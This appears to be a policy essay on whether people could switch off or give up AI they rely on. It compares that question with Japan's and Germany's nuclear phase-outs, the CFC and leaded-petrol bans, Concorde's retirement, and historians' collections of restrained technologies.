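Open-weight models still need chips and electricity, so people can switch off any copy they can find, but copies can be hard to find. A server with eight AI chips can run many open-weight models and uses roughly 10 kilowatts. The Texas threshold of 75 megawatts is 7,500 times as much. Inspectors can easily locate a site as big as Colossus 2, but they would struggle to find one server among the ordinary computers in an office building. Physical control will probably last longer over training the largest models, which requires far more chips in one place, than over running existing ones.

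An organisation may find it easier to give up an open-weight model on its own terms. The insurer could run a copy on its own server and switch it off whenever it liked, and no supplier or foreign government could take it away before the insurer had trained new clerks. But a regulator who wanted all insurers to stop using the model would have to deal with each one separately, instead of sending one letter to a supplier.

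### Why people might leave the power on

The events of 2026 support the claim that people can stop AI systems, at least those that law-abiding companies run in large data centres. They do not show that people could tolerate the effects of stopping systems they rely on. The claims office that kept 30 of its 100 clerks would need 14 weeks to return to full strength, whether switching off its AI took a second or a month. A faster shutdown would make matters worse, because the office would have less time to hire before it lost the AI.

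People's physical control might also weaken if machines could maintain themselves. The forecasts of the automated coder and of AGI offer little guidance on when that could happen, because they mainly concern mental work. People might still be replacing chips, repairing pumps and maintaining power lines after both existed. Kulveit and colleagues do not say when machines might be able to do physical work as well, though their worst case, in which people could not even keep themselves alive, seems to require it.

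As long as AI needs human labour, technicians could in principle stop it by refusing to work. This would give them some bargaining power, but it would not make the rest of society less dependent on AI. If the technicians at a data centre went on strike, hospitals and businesses that relied on its AI would probably press them to return, or press the government to replace them.

Dependence can also limit when people may lawfully use an off switch. Butler Snow notes that Texas's disconnection rule applies only to "non-critical" loads. A data centre that trains models or produces advertising text would have little claim to be critical. But if hospitals used it to decide which patients to see first, and insurers used it to pay claims, its owner could reasonably ask for an exemption. If the legislature granted one, the data centre would keep its power even in the emergencies for which Texas wrote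 the rule.

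## How Japan and Germany gave up nuclear power

The stoppages of 2026 mostly affected AI systems that hardly anyone relied on. Japan and Germany are a harder test of whether reliance can be reversed, because after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, both countries switched off reactors that homes, hospitals and factories were using every day. Both kept using electricity but produced it in other ways. The equivalent for AI would be an economy that still settled claims and read scans but had people do the work again.

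### Japan's fourteen months

Nuclear reactors supplied an average of 30% of Japan's electricity between 1987 and 2011, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Japan's fossil-fueled generation remains high because of continuing nuclear plant outages* (2013). The consultancy Enerdata puts the share just before the Fukushima accident at 25%.

The reactors that had survived the earthquake and tsunami closed one by one rather than under a single order. The authorities required each one to undergo a stress test, a computer simulation of how it would withstand a natural disaster. When a reactor stopped for its regular maintenance and refuelling, its owner had to submit the test results and wait for approval before restarting it. The last of the country's 54 reactors shut down on 5 May 2012, almost 14 months after the accident. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) notes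 that this left Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years. Two reactors at the Ohi power station ran from July 2012 until September 2013, and after that Japan had no reactors running until August 2015.

Power stations that burn fuel filled most of the gap. They produced 64% of Japan's electricity in the first four months of 2011 and 90% in the same months of 2012, according to the EIA. Enerdata's percentages are lower but show a similar jump. If total output had stayed the same, these stations would have produced about 40% more. Nobody can build that many power stations in a year, so most of the extra electricity must have come from existing ones that had been idle or running below capacity. The stations burned more gas and oil, while coal use barely changed. In January 2012 Japan's use of liquefied natural gas reached a record of nearly 9 billion cubic feet a day, about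 2 billion more than in early 2011.

People also used less electricity. In fiscal year 2015, the ten main power companies got 126.8 billion kilowatt-hours more from fuel-burning stations than in 2010. That was less than half the increase an official committee had assumed, according to the Renewable Energy Institute (2016), which attributes the difference to energy savings and renewable power.

Japan's government said that replacing the reactors' output had added ¥3.6 trillion to the country's fuel bill in fiscal year 2013. The Japan Renewable Energy Foundation's *Is the Shutdown of Nuclear Reactors Really Costing 3.6 Trillion Yen?* (2014) objected that the government had assumed fossil fuel replaced every lost unit of nuclear electricity. Allowing for electricity savings reduced the figure to ¥2.4 trillion. The foundation then removed the effects of higher gas prices and a weaker yen, which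 it attributed to other causes, and arrived at ¥1.6 trillion.

The first correction is sound, but the second is less convincing. A country that replaces reactors with imported gas takes on the risk that gas prices will rise or its currency will weaken. Japan was also the world's largest importer of liquefied gas, so its extra purchases may have raised the price. By the government's measure, Japan's energy self-sufficiency fell from 20.2% in fiscal year 2010 to under 7% within a few years.

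Higher energy prices affected households and firms that had no part in the decision. Households had cut other spending to pay for energy, according to a government white paper summarised by the industry body JAIF. In a government survey of small and medium-sized firms in October 2014, about 80% reported higher costs for energy and raw materials, and about 40% said their ordinary profits had fallen by more than a tenth. Some of that would have happened anyway, because the weaker yen made all imports more expensive.

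Counting saved electricity as saved money also leaves out what people went without. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that higher prices led people to use less energy, and that the resulting deaths in very cold weather outnumbered those caused by the accident. This is a serious harm, but it doesn't settle whether Japan was wrong to stop, because it stopped to prevent another accident.

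### Germany's schedule

Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity, 12 gigawatts, in 2011, although its exit from nuclear power is often described as gradual. The government scheduled the rest for closure by 2022. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) describes how the government reaffirmed that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine, even though Germany was getting 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia. The last three reactors closed in 2023.

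The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied what replaced the lost electricity and how that affected people's health. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German power station would produce in each hour. The model accounted for demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the transmission network. They estimated the effect of the phase-out by comparing it as it happened with a scenario in which the reactors had kept running.

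They found that coal and imported electricity had been the main replacements, even though the country was building so much wind and solar power. Suppose reactors produce 100 units of electricity, coal 200, and wind and solar 50. Ten years later the reactors have gone, wind and solar produce 150, and coal still produces 200. Wind and solar have grown by as much as the reactors used to produce, but if they would have grown that much anyway, the country could have kept its reactors and cut coal to 100. On that comparison, the phase-out is responsible for 100 units of coal power.

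*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022) estimates the cost at €3–8 billion a year. Most of this is the value it assigns to deaths from air pollution caused by burning fossil fuels. It concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worth it.

The estimate is sensitive to the value placed on each death. In an earlier draft with the same title, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) put the cost at about $12 billion a year, with deaths accounting for over 70%. The draft counted 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Dividing the cost of those deaths by their number gives at least $7.6 million per death. A lower value would reduce the total cost but not the number of deaths.

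It is also hard to know how much wind and solar power Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. Deschenes says coal and imports remain the main replacements for nuclear power even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. But if the closures won wind and solar power political support they would otherwise have lacked, a Germany that kept its reactors might have burned more coal than the model predicts.

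The benefit is even harder to measure, because it consists mainly of accidents that do not happen. Suppose a serious accident would cost €500 billion, a figure invented for this example. Spending €3 billion a year to prevent one makes sense if the yearly risk is above 0.6%, or about one accident in 167 years. At €8 billion a year, the risk would have to be above 1.6%, or about one in 63 years. Someone who expected a costlier accident could accept the economists' figures for air pollution and still favour closing the reactors.

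### What planning changed

| | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the accident to the last closure | 14 months | 12 years, with about half of capacity closed in the first |
| How the reactors stopped | They could not restart after maintenance without approval | The government closed some at once and set an end date for the rest |
| Main replacements | Gas, oil and energy savings | Coal and imported electricity |
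| Estimated yearly cost | ¥1.6–3.6 trillion in extra fuel | €3–8 billion, mostly for deaths from air pollution |
| Reactors in use in 2026 | 15 had restarted by February | None |

The two costs can't be compared directly, because one is a fuel bill and the other is mostly a monetary value placed on lives lost. Japan also lost nearly all its nuclear power in the first year or so, while Germany kept about half.

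Germany's long schedule seems to have helped less than one might expect. Jarvis and his colleagues found that coal and imports were still replacing the lost nuclear power in 2019, eight years after the first closures. A schedule gives people time to build replacements, but the reactors that closed in 2011 had to be replaced with whatever was already available. Similarly, an insurer that withdrew half of its AI immediately and the rest over ten years could train clerks to replace the second half, but it would have to replace the first half with clerks it already had.

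A schedule also has to last through changes of government and circumstances. Germany's did, even during an energy crisis, probably in large part because the public supported it. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes traces this support to an anti-nuclear movement that began in the 1970s and helped found the Green party, and to memories of the Chernobyl accident. South Korea, by contrast, put its phase-out on hold over concerns about energy security.

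A similar movement against AI would have to ask people to give up a product they use, which supporters of Germany's nuclear phase-out did not have to do. Most Germans could not tell whether their electricity came from a reactor or a coal-fired power station, but a person who uses an AI system every day would notice its absence immediately.

### Why other power stations could take over

Spare capacity was the main reason Japan could shut down its reactors. Electricity is expensive to store, so power companies need enough stations to meet demand in the busiest hour of the year, and many stand idle at other times. Office work, by contrast, can wait, so an insurer can employ enough clerks for an average week and let claims build up in a busy one, which leaves it with few spare staff.

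People also cannot increase their output as much as a half-used power station can. If clerks can work a tenth more than usual for a few months, they could take over from an AI system without new hiring only if it had been doing no more than about 9% of the work. If customers also accepted a tenth fewer decisions, the limit would rise to about 18%. In the earlier example, 30 of the original 100 clerks remained, so each would have had to do the work of more than three.

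An employer that wants spare human capacity will therefore have to pay for it deliberately, whereas Japan's power companies had spare generating capacity mainly because of how they meet peak demand. The employer will also have to maintain that capacity. An owner can mothball a gas turbine for years with some maintenance, but a clerk without work will find another job, and one who stays will eventually retire.

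Countries can sometimes use spare capacity abroad. Germany imported electricity, and some of it may have come from reactors in France, which gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. If so, Germany continued to use nuclear power after closing its own reactors. A country that gave up AI might similarly send its insurance claims to a foreign company that still used it. Its own clerks would be no better able to process claims than before, and it would depend on a supplier it could not regulate.

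A second condition was that the replacement was identical to the original. A kilowatt-hour from gas runs the same machines as one from uranium, so factories did not have to change anything. AI meets this condition only for some work. A policyholder can receive the same payment whether a clerk or an AI system approved it. But the Pentagon had to rework prompts and software just to replace one AI model with another, and a person is a much less exact substitute for a model. A company that promises customers an answer within seconds could not keep that promise with clerks.

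The comparison with reactors also assumes that people can do what AI does in other ways. That is true of deciding claims. It may not be true of work that organisations take on only because AI makes it possible, such as reading every document in an archive of millions. For that kind of work, giving up AI would be more like giving up electricity than giving up one way of generating it.

The authorities also had an unusual amount of control, because they were dealing with a few dozen large reactors in known locations, owned by a small number of companies. A government could reach the leading AI suppliers almost as easily, but not every firm running its own copy of an open-weight model.

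Part of Japan's procedure could be useful for AI. Because its reactors had to stop for maintenance, officials could keep them closed by withholding permission to restart, instead of ordering 54 closures and defending each one. The owners then had to show that their reactors were safe. AI systems do not have to stop for maintenance, but a regulator could require regular interruptions. It might require insurers to run their claims departments without AI for one week a year, and to obtain approval before switching it on again. Each interruption would show how much of the work the remaining clerks could do. An insurer that had let nearly all its clerks go would discover that it had too few during a planned week instead of an emergency.

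Finally, both countries reacted to an accident that everybody could see. Germany acted even though the accident happened abroad, which suggests that an AI disaster in one country could prompt other governments to act. But the public may not react most strongly to the greatest danger. Deschenes points out that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal-fired power station. By his estimates, Germany replaced a visible danger with a less visible and more costly one.

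Institutions could abandon AI too readily or keep relying on it for too long. If an AI system contributed to one widely reported death, a hospital might stop using it and then lose more patients because doctors took longer to read scans. But a slow loss of skill might never cause an incident that would lead a government to intervene.

### The difficulty of starting again

Japan has since reversed its policy of withdrawal. In 2014 its government promised to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. Its energy plan of February 2025 called for maximum use of existing reactors, partly because the government expected AI data centres to need more electricity. In July 2026 the government announced a policy of replacing two to five reactors by the 2040s.

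Japan has been slow to restart its reactors. *10 questions for understanding the current energy situation* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), counts 15 reactors that had restarted by February 2026 and 24 that were to be dismantled. Nuclear power supplied 0.9% of electricity in fiscal year 2013 and 9.4% in 2024, still less than a third of its former average share. EIA expected the five reactors that restarted in 2018 to save about 5 million tonnes of gas imports in 2019, equal to 10% of the gas Japan's power stations consumed. Each restart therefore reduces the fuel bill, and owners have good reason to want more.

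Part of the delay comes from rules that did not exist when the reactors stopped. A new regulator, established in September 2012, introduced stricter standards the following July. In METI's example from one power company, the required height of the sea wall rose from 14.8 to 29 metres, and the ground shaking that the plant must withstand rose by more than 70%. Owners must also build facilities to keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack. In November 2026 the power company TEPCO said its delay in building one would postpone the start of reactor 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

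To restart reactors, owners need public trust as well as equipment. The governor of Niigata approved the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in November 2025, and reactor 6 started in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months offline. That month it emerged that another company, Chubu Electric Power, had falsified data about earthquake resistance at its Hamaoka power station. In September its president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there.

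A company can also lose its experienced staff during a long closure. The January restart was TEPCO's first since the accident, so for more than 13 years its employees could train on simulators or with other companies, but not on a working reactor of their own. If careers last 40 years and employees are evenly spread by age, about a third of a workforce retires in that time, and none of their replacements will have run one of the company's reactors. The one-third estimate is an illustration, and TEPCO may have kept more of its experienced staff.

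These difficulties give officials a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a technology, because they may not be able to bring it back quickly if they were wrong. AI should be easier to bring back. Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 the day after the government lifted its controls, since a stored model doesn't deteriorate while it is out of use. An insurer that stopped using its claims system for a month could restart it at little cost, provided its supplier still offered the service. During that month, it would learn whether its clerks could do the work, while it still had time to hire more.

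## Other technologies that were abandoned, and those that were not

Japan and Germany gave up the same technology after the same accident, so they are little more than one example. Researchers studying whether people could hold back AI have collected others, and two of these collections are large enough to be worth sorting.

Matthijs Maas, who works on AI governance, compiled the bigger list. In comments on an online forum, he put it at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and said that many needed much more investigation. He named about 20 in an essay, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. His examples go well beyond that definition. They include the flying shuttle, which weavers lacked for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and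 mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than one would expect if governments and companies had only followed their interests. He thinks people underestimate it because the weapons that countries built are better remembered than the ones they cancelled. He is less hopeful about AI. Those who held back on their own often faced long and uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, whereas AI companies have had something to sell at nearly every stage.

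AI Impacts, a research group, uses a narrower criterion. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. This would include an insurer whose directors gave up a profitable AI system to protect other people, but not a company that dropped a product because it was losing money.

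AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have the most influence early on. For years they treated geoengineering as taboo, and after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them when something they approve goes wrong and give them little credit when it goes well.

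AI Impacts itself raises the biggest doubt about these lessons, which is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the abandoned technologies. Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world, but no single company or country could collect most of that. A firm that uses AI keeps a larger share of the benefit, so it has more to lose by stopping.

### How few of the cases involve reliance

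Katja Grace of AI Impacts has a similar list, from fracking to human cloning. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". One of her examples is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is good evidence that people can leave an enormous benefit unclaimed for a decade, but weak evidence that they could give up one they already had, because hospitals were not yet using penicillin.

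The same distinction rules out most of the other cases. Maas's essay and AI Impacts' published list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, together have 32 entries, counting the essay's cancelled American missiles and space weapons as one. This table sorts them roughly by how much people had come to depend on the technology, and a few entries overlap.

| Kind of case | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
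| Never adopted, or only delayed | 23 | Geoengineering, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet |
| Dropped after limited use | 5 | Airships, weather control in the Vietnam War, the electric cars of the 1900s |
| Withdrawn after wide reliance | 2 clear, 2 debatable | Nuclear power in some countries, CFCs; guns in Japan, weapons that some armies gave up |

Only the cases in the last row bear directly on whether people could reverse their reliance on AI. They make up between 6% and 13% of the entries. If the same share held for Maas's full list, it would contain 10 to 20 such cases. That is a guess, since he probably chose his essay's examples because they were striking.

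Guns in Japan may not count as an abandoned technology. Maas describes a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from the early 17th century, while another collection of historical bans lists it as lasting a century. Historians have questioned whether Japan really gave up guns. The shoguns controlled who could own them, but many farmers kept guns to drive animals off their crops. Japan was also at peace for most of the period, so its warriors needed them less.

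Even nuclear power is more an example of restraint than of withdrawal. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, who investigated the AI Impacts cases, argues that governments could halt AI progress without a police state or a collapse. Its evidence is that American regulation made new reactors uneconomical for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing. But the United States did not reverse its existing reliance on nuclear power. It kept most of its reactors, which have supplied about 20% of its electricity since the late 1980s. Heninger also thinks it is much easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to stop it from spreading afterwards, and withdrawal comes later still.

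### CFCs, leaded petrol and Concorde

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and fire extinguishers. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted a general convention on the problem in 1985, then set binding limits in the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first the protocol required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but later changes banned them from 1996 in industrialised countries and from 2010 elsewhere, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers. A speaker told the treaty's members that some people called the 2010 deadline its "acid test" (United Nations Environment Programme, 2019).

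The treaty passed, and countries have since withdrawn 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than the industry changed, and the WMO expects a full recovery to take decades more. At its worst in 2025, the hole over Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, about a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026).

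Nobody had to give up refrigeration, because chemical companies developed other coolants, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer. Some HFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut their use as well (王, 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*). A regulator who ordered insurers to replace one AI model with another could similarly fix the known fault and find a different one in the replacement some years later.

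The Montreal Protocol also dealt with two problems that would arise in any joint withdrawal from AI. One is the competitor who stays outside the agreement, like the foreign insurer who could take customers from two insurers bound by a rule. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) lists an article on controlling trade with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and its export markets. Such controls would be harder to arrange for AI. An inspector can test the gas in a refrigerator, but a letter settling an insurance claim may look the same whether a clerk at home or an AI system abroad decided the claim.

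The other problem is the cost to poorer countries. The preamble to the *Montreal Protocol* refers to their needs and to the transfer of alternative technologies, and industrialised countries set up a fund to pay for the change. By March 2007, some 49 countries had pledged over $2.2 billion, and 146 of the treaty's 191 members qualified for help, according to CETESB (2014), the environmental agency of the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Spread over the 16 years from 1991, that is about $140 million a year, or a few per cent of the yearly cost that economists estimated for Germany's nuclear phase-out. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the fund did not cover what companies and customers in rich countries spent. Still, it is a small sum for the help it bought. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that most countries met most of their targets well ahead of schedule.

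Leaded petrol was also a mass product, and most American drivers used it for decades. Refiners added a lead compound to stop engines knocking, but lead is poisonous and particularly harmful to children's brains. US regulators issued the first rules for reducing lead in petrol in 1973, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

Drivers hardly had to change their habits, because filling stations sold both kinds of petrol during the changeover. From the mid-1970s most new cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so their owners bought unleaded. People with older cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they scrapped those cars, and few drivers still needed it by the time it was banned. A regulator could try something similar with AI by requiring every new claims department to be able to work without it and exempting existing ones. But software doesn't wear out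 as cars do, so an insurer might keep its old system for as long as the exemption lasted.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was far easier to give up. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they had 14 between them, each with about 100 seats. In April 2003 they announced its retirement, and by late October both had stopped flying passengers in it. Their customers took ordinary jets and spent roughly twice as long crossing the Atlantic. The airlines blamed weak demand and rising maintenance costs, so Concorde would fail AI Impacts' test for a resisted temptation because it was no longer profitable when they gave it up.

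| | CFCs | Leaded petrol in the United States | Concorde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who depended on it | Owners and makers of refrigerators, air conditioners and sprays worldwide | Most drivers | Two airlines and a small number of passengers |
| What replaced it | Other chemicals, including HFCs | Unleaded petrol | Slower aircraft |
| From decision to end | 23 years (1987–2010) | 23 years (1973–1996) | About six months in 2003 |
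| Who paid | Manufacturers and customers, with a fund from industrialised countries for poorer ones | Refiners and drivers | The airlines, and passengers in lost time |

The withdrawals of CFCs and leaded petrol both took 23 years by coincidence, but in both cases governments also began by ordering a reduction rather than a ban. A reduction was easier to accept and gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. Once those substitutes were on sale, a ban cost much less than it would have at the start.

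The claims office that kept 30 of its 100 clerks could use the same method. A regulator could cap the share of claims that AI may decide at 70% and lower the cap by five percentage points a year. The office would then have to hire five clerks a year instead of five a week, and the change would take 14 years instead of 14 weeks. The AI system would keep handling the remaining claims, so no backlog would form. The method is useless if the system is dangerous now. It would suit a harm that builds up slowly, as the damage to the ozone layer did, if the regulator could keep lowering the cap for 14 years despite the insurers' objections.

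Chemical companies could also make money from the change by selling the new coolants, and refiners could sell unleaded petrol. If a customer switches to a competing AI company's model, that competitor gains business and may lobby for the switch. But every AI company loses a customer who goes back to clerks, so the whole industry has a reason to oppose that change.

### The technologies that stayed

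Electricity, motor vehicles and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries use them for many different tasks. No country has chosen to give up any of them after they became widespread. Some countries have lost electricity, but through war or poverty. Religious communities such as the Amish refuse some modern technologies, but the Amish mostly never adopted them. None of the three appears as a failure of restraint in Maas's essay or on AI Impacts' list, because the purpose of both was to find technologies that people held back.

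A list like that isn't enough to work out how often societies withdraw from technologies they rely on heavily. If historians had found 20 withdrawals, that would be half of all cases if societies had relied that heavily on only 40 technologies, but 1% if they had relied that heavily on 2,000. The list would be the same either way, and a reader who saw only the list could easily become too hopeful that reliance on AI can be reversed.

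Collections by people who doubt restraint have similar faults. The technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for official bans by a nation, culture or religious group over the last thousand years and found about 40. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, he concludes that bans only postpone a technology and have become shorter as technology has sped up. But his chart of how long bans lasted leaves out every ban still in force, which would include the ban on CFCs. On a chart drawn in 2010, a ban that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted less than 20 years, while one from 1600 could have lasted four centuries. Recent bans would therefore look short even if bans had not become any less durable.

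In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) choose examples that support the opposite case from Maas's. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and they argue that nobody can stop this. In their view, people can easily restrain a technology when an alternative works about as well for about the same price, as with nuclear power. They consider the real test to be a technology with no equal. They cite nuclear weapons, which several countries built and kept despite efforts to limit them, and strong encryption, which the United States tried to restrict in the 1990s before giving up within five years. They accept human cloning as an exception, but think it would take at least decades to give any country an advantage.

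CFCs, leaded petrol, Concorde and nuclear power all had substitutes, which supports Mechanize's argument. But Mechanize overstates its nuclear weapons example. Heninger counts about ten countries with such weapons, far fewer than could have built them, and notes that no country has tested a bigger bomb than the one tested in 1961. Mechanize also makes the broader claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies whatever they choose. Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objected that this ignores the possibility that humanity could become better at acting together. Drago's *Technocalvinism* argues that people can still influence which technologies they develop first. This dispute is mostly about invention, though. Even if Mechanize is right that somebody will build AI that can do every job, an insurer might still be able to stop using it.

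To find out how often people withdraw a technology they rely on, a researcher would have to choose the sample before looking at the results. One way would be to take trade statistics from 1950, list every product that at least a tenth of households or firms used, and follow each one to the present. Most would either still be in use or, like the typewriter, be obsolete. Obsolescence should not count as withdrawal, because people abandoned typewriters when they got something better. The list would not include Concorde, but it would include CFCs and leaded petrol, which the researcher would have found without knowing what later happened to them. Neither Maas's essay nor AI Impacts' list mentions leaded petrol, so collecting cases of restraint can miss real withdrawals as well as exaggerate how often they happen.

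The researcher should also record whether anybody with the power to withdraw a product ever seriously tried. The question about AI is what would happen if people had a strong reason to stop using it, and with most products they never had one, so the survival of electricity and computers is less discouraging than it looks. No government has decided that electricity was too dangerous to keep and then failed to get rid of it. Motor vehicles are more worrying, because they visibly kill and injure people every day, and countries have responded with seat belts and speed limits instead of giving them up. Most people probably think the benefits are worth it, but their towns and jobs already depend on the car, so it is hard to tell whether they are choosing freely or are locked in.

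Three technologies are also too few to establish a general rule. Even if each had had a 50% chance of being abandoned somewhere, there would have been a one-in-eight chance that no country abandoned any of them. The record is stronger evidence than that calculation suggests, because nearly 200 countries could have abandoned these technologies and none did. But those countries trade and compete with one another, so their decisions are far from independent.

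### Whether AI is more like a fuel or like the car

Someone who expects reliance on AI to stay reversible can answer that people often withdraw parts of a general-purpose technology and keep the rest. For example, they took the lead out of car fuel and changed the gas in refrigerators, but kept using both machines. Places Journal illustrates an article on vanished objects with the flying boat, the incandescent bulb and the instruments surgeons once used for lobotomies, but people still fly, light their homes and have operations. In most of these cases, users could get much the same result in another way.

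Organisations have also abandoned some AI systems. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) collected cases by searching a database of AI incidents for responses such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", and found enough to study why organisations give systems up. But it left out systems that were later reinstated and included some that were abandoned before anyone used them. The collection therefore confirms that organisations drop individual systems, but it does not show what share of withdrawals last or how many involved systems that anyone relied on.

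Whether AI counts as a part depends first on where the fault lies. If one company's model gives dangerous medical advice, hospitals can replace it as refiners replaced lead. If the trouble comes from one use, such as letting AI refuse insurance claims without review, a regulator can forbid that use and leave the rest. But if every capable model had the same fault, perhaps because companies train them in similar ways, people would have to give up AI as a whole, at least for serious work.

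AI might be replaceable in the way a nuclear reactor is, as one of several ways to produce electricity. In this comparison, office work is the electricity, and both AI and people can produce it. That holds only while enough people can still do the work. If too few can, AI could become harder to give up, as electricity is, even if the software stays the same.

Unlike an open-weight AI model, lead and CFCs have to be produced continually, so a government can soon end the supply by closing the refineries and chemical plants. It has no similar way to stop people using their copies of a model. The University of Michigan School of Information argues that digital technologies are particularly hard to withdraw, and contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which a treaty has helped to confine to eight or nine countries.

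The other difference is that a single AI model can do many unrelated jobs. Makers of aerosol cans could stop using CFCs while asthma patients kept their CFC inhalers, because each industry bought the chemicals for its own purpose and could switch on its own schedule. Regulators could likewise let a hospital keep a faulty model longer than a marketing agency, but they would first have to find out which hospitals used it and for what. The hospital would then need to use the extra years to train people, or it would reach the deadline with fewer staff who could work without AI than it had at the start.
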